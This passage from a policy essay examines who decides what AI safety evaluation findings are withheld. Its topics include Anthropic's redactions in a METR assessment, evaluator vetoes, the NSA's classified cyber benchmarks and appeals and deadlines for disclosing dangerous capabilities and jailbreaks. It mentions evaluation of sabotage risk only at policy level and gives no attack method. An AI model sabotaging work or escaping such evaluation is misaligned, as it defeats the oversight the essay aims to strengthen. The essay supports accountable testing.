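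Byrne (2026) replied the same day, in a letter with the same title. He accepted that there was a case for keeping commercially sensitive material out of print, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. This is a sensible request, because rivals would learn nothing from a copy that the committee read in private, unless someone leaked it. Anthropic could argue that committees do leak, and that eleven politicians would struggle to interpret training metrics. The committee could address both concerns by sending one cleared adviser to read the report at the company's office.

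Byrne also wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition before public safety. That is a little harsh on a company that gave METR access and allowed it to publish an unwelcome conclusion, when the law required neither. But unlike the other deciders, a legislature can demand an explanation on behalf of people who have never heard of METR, and Byrne got a written answer in a week. He couldn't easily compel more, because Commons committees can formally call for papers but have very weak means of enforcing their requests, especially against a foreign company. The US Congress can issue subpoenas, and Mowshowitz, who accepted the redactions as necessary to get a report at all, urged it to do so.

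Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published three weeks before METR's assessment, makes the company's case for this arrangement. The company says it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It therefore gives evaluators deep access and lets them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. Evaluators had that access for the November report, which gives their conclusions but much less of the evidence.

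A contract can also let the developer block publication of the evaluator's findings, which Charnock and colleagues call an exit clause. In the version they describe, the public would still learn the purpose and dates of the review, and they acknowledge that such a clause might persuade reluctant companies to take part. But if one review in five found something serious, and a company blocked all of those and, for innocent reasons, 5% of the rest, a reader who saw dates without findings should put the chance of a serious problem at 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.04), or about 83%. A company that blocked a report for an innocent reason could not prove it, and everyone else would know that something was probably wrong without knowing what to fix.

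Even an unused veto can do harm, because an evaluator who expects one may soften their report. Only the people involved can know whether Anthropic's unused veto affected the draft of Jurkovic and colleagues' October review. Evaluators can get access without accepting a veto. Charnock and colleagues note that in METR's pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI earlier in 2026, the companies provided non-public information without requiring METR to get their approval to publish.

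One recommendation is to give the developer a short period to correct factual errors and a narrow right of redaction, while the evaluator keeps editorial control. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed similar limits. Under his proposal, a developer could redact material that was security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but not findings that were merely unfavourable. The term "commercially sensitive" is the weak point because it would cover everything Anthropic removed in November. A narrower rule might allow commercial redactions only where the evaluator agreed that a rival could use the passage.

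### The NSA's two jobs

The NSA decides what counts as hazardous in the American government's classified cyber tests, and the objection is to its position more than its expertise. A proposal in *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy organisation, points out that the June executive order gives the NSA a part in building the benchmark and gives its director the final say on which models meet it. No outsider has both the knowledge and the access to catch a mistake.

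If the NSA wrongly decides that a model is covered, the developer loses weeks and the government wastes effort, but if it misses a model that should be covered, that model goes on sale without the safeguards it needs. FAS adds that developers can't see what the test measures or check that the agency treats competitors alike, so they may stop volunteering.

FAS would have federally funded research and development centres do the testing. These non-profit laboratories, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, work under long-term contracts with government agencies and already have secure buildings and cleared staff. A centre would test the model against the classified benchmark and report that it "exceeds threshold", "does not exceed threshold" or is "undetermined", along with the methods and limitations. The NSA's director would still make the decision. FAS estimates the cost at roughly $30 million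 to $75 million in the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that, but says the Defense Department would need to make a proper estimate.

The centres would be independent of the developers, who would not fund them. They would be less independent of the NSA, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would sponsor and pay them. FAS presents the centres' duty to disclose their activities fully to the sponsor as a safeguard for secrets. It is one, but it also makes the centres unlikely to voice public criticism. The proposal would make the classified verdicts more reliable, but none would become public, because the reports would go to the sponsoring agency. The remedy would be stronger if the centre also had to write a short unclassified summary and the NSA had to justify any change to it.

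FAS wants NIST to consult the public and then publish the criteria an organisation must meet to become a trusted partner with early access to a covered model. It cites as a warning the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a government partnership set up in 2021 that never published clear criteria for membership. The collaborative's first members were mostly large technology and security companies, and its parent agency's advisers later asked for more transparency about how to join.

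### Reasons, deadlines and appeals

Whoever decides, some procedures make bad decisions less likely.

The easiest check is to require a written reason for each omission. An official who has to write a reason such as "this paragraph names the setting that disabled the model's safeguards" will notice when she has no such reason. A single sentence covering every redaction, such as White's, doesn't have that effect. Where a reason would reveal the secret, as METR found with some of Anthropic's redactions, the decider can give the reason to a cleared reviewer and publish only the category.

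Evaluators can help review what developers withhold. In 2025, METR examined the redactions in an Anthropic report on sabotage risk and found them justified on balance and accurately marked. METR reviewed the February 2026 report in a version that included five passages redacted from the public one. Assessing such omissions should be a standard part of an evaluator's job.

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is poor, and in this field it nearly always is. Suppose that publishing a score would bring 5 points of benefit, and that experts put the expected harm anywhere between 1 and 10. On the same evidence, the score stays secret if the person who wants to publish it has to prove that it is safe, but is published if the person who wants to withhold it has to prove that it is dangerous.

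In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a film censor must prove that a film is not protected by the right to free speech, must go to court promptly, and can hold the film back only briefly in the meantime. For AI findings, it would be reasonable to split the burden of proof. Anyone who wants to withhold a verdict, a score or a test's limitations should have to justify it, while anyone who wants to publish harmful outputs, or hazardous test items with their answers, should have to show that this material adds nothing to what an attacker could easily get.

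Expiry dates on secrecy help only if renewal takes some effort. Secrecy orders on American patent applications last one year, but agencies can renew them, and more than 5,000 are in force. For AI, a sensible default would be to publish most withheld details after six months unless someone who didn't make the original decision writes a new reason to withhold them. Instructions for making a pathogen don't go out of date the way hacking techniques do, so their expiry date should trigger a review rather than publication.

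An appeal is worth having if the body that hears it has no stake in the outcome. The panel that hears appeals about classified documents often overrules the agencies, even though its members are security officials, which suggests that it helps a lot to have someone other than the original decision-maker review a case. An AI panel could be small and permanent, with perhaps five members who have security clearances and together understand hacking, biology, public health and the needs of people who defend ordinary networks. It should take no money from developers, and a testing agency shouldn't choose its members or set its agenda. Osterholm criticized the bird flu board for this kind of agency control. If the panel had to decide each case within 30 days and publish its votes, it would be faster than a court and easier to hold to account than an agency. It would need a statute to cover developers'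 findings as well as the government's.

People also have to know that a finding was withheld before they can appeal. Evaluators and developers would know, so they should have the right to appeal. A public list of withheld findings, with the model's name and the type of danger, would let legislators and journalists appeal too. In the rare case where naming the danger is itself hazardous, the list could give only the model and the date.

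Some findings should be published after a delay rather than never. In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) propose a scheme based loosely on how security researchers report software flaws. A developer, government tester or independent researcher who finds a dangerous capability reports it to a coordinator inside the US government. The coordinator passes serious reports to "defenders", mainly agencies and companies that can act on them. The aim is to give defenders as much time as possible before the information becomes public. In one hypothetical case, a developer finds before release that its model is good at attacking computer systems, and works with the government to use that ability to protect critical infrastructure.

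In interviews, experts repeatedly said that existing definitions of a dangerous capability were too vague. With such vague definitions, the coordinator would receive everything from companies afraid of liability and nothing from those unsure of their legal protection.

"As much time as possible" is also a poor rule for accountability, because an agency can always use another month. In software security, the researcher who finds a flaw usually sets a deadline. CERT/CC, a long-established American coordinator, normally publishes 45 days after first reporting the flaw to the software's maker, and Google's Project Zero gives the maker 90 days. The deadline presses the maker to fix the flaw and lets everyone know in advance when it will be made public.

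Testers could adopt the same practice for hacking abilities and jailbreaks. If a model could break into one brand of hospital software, they would name the brand to the manufacturer and the coordinator immediately, and to the public after 90 days. An extension would need a written reason and the appeal panel's consent. Biological dangers are harder to fix, because better screening of DNA orders or a new vaccine may take years. For those, the deadline should apply to explaining what the government has done about the danger, while the recipe stays secret.
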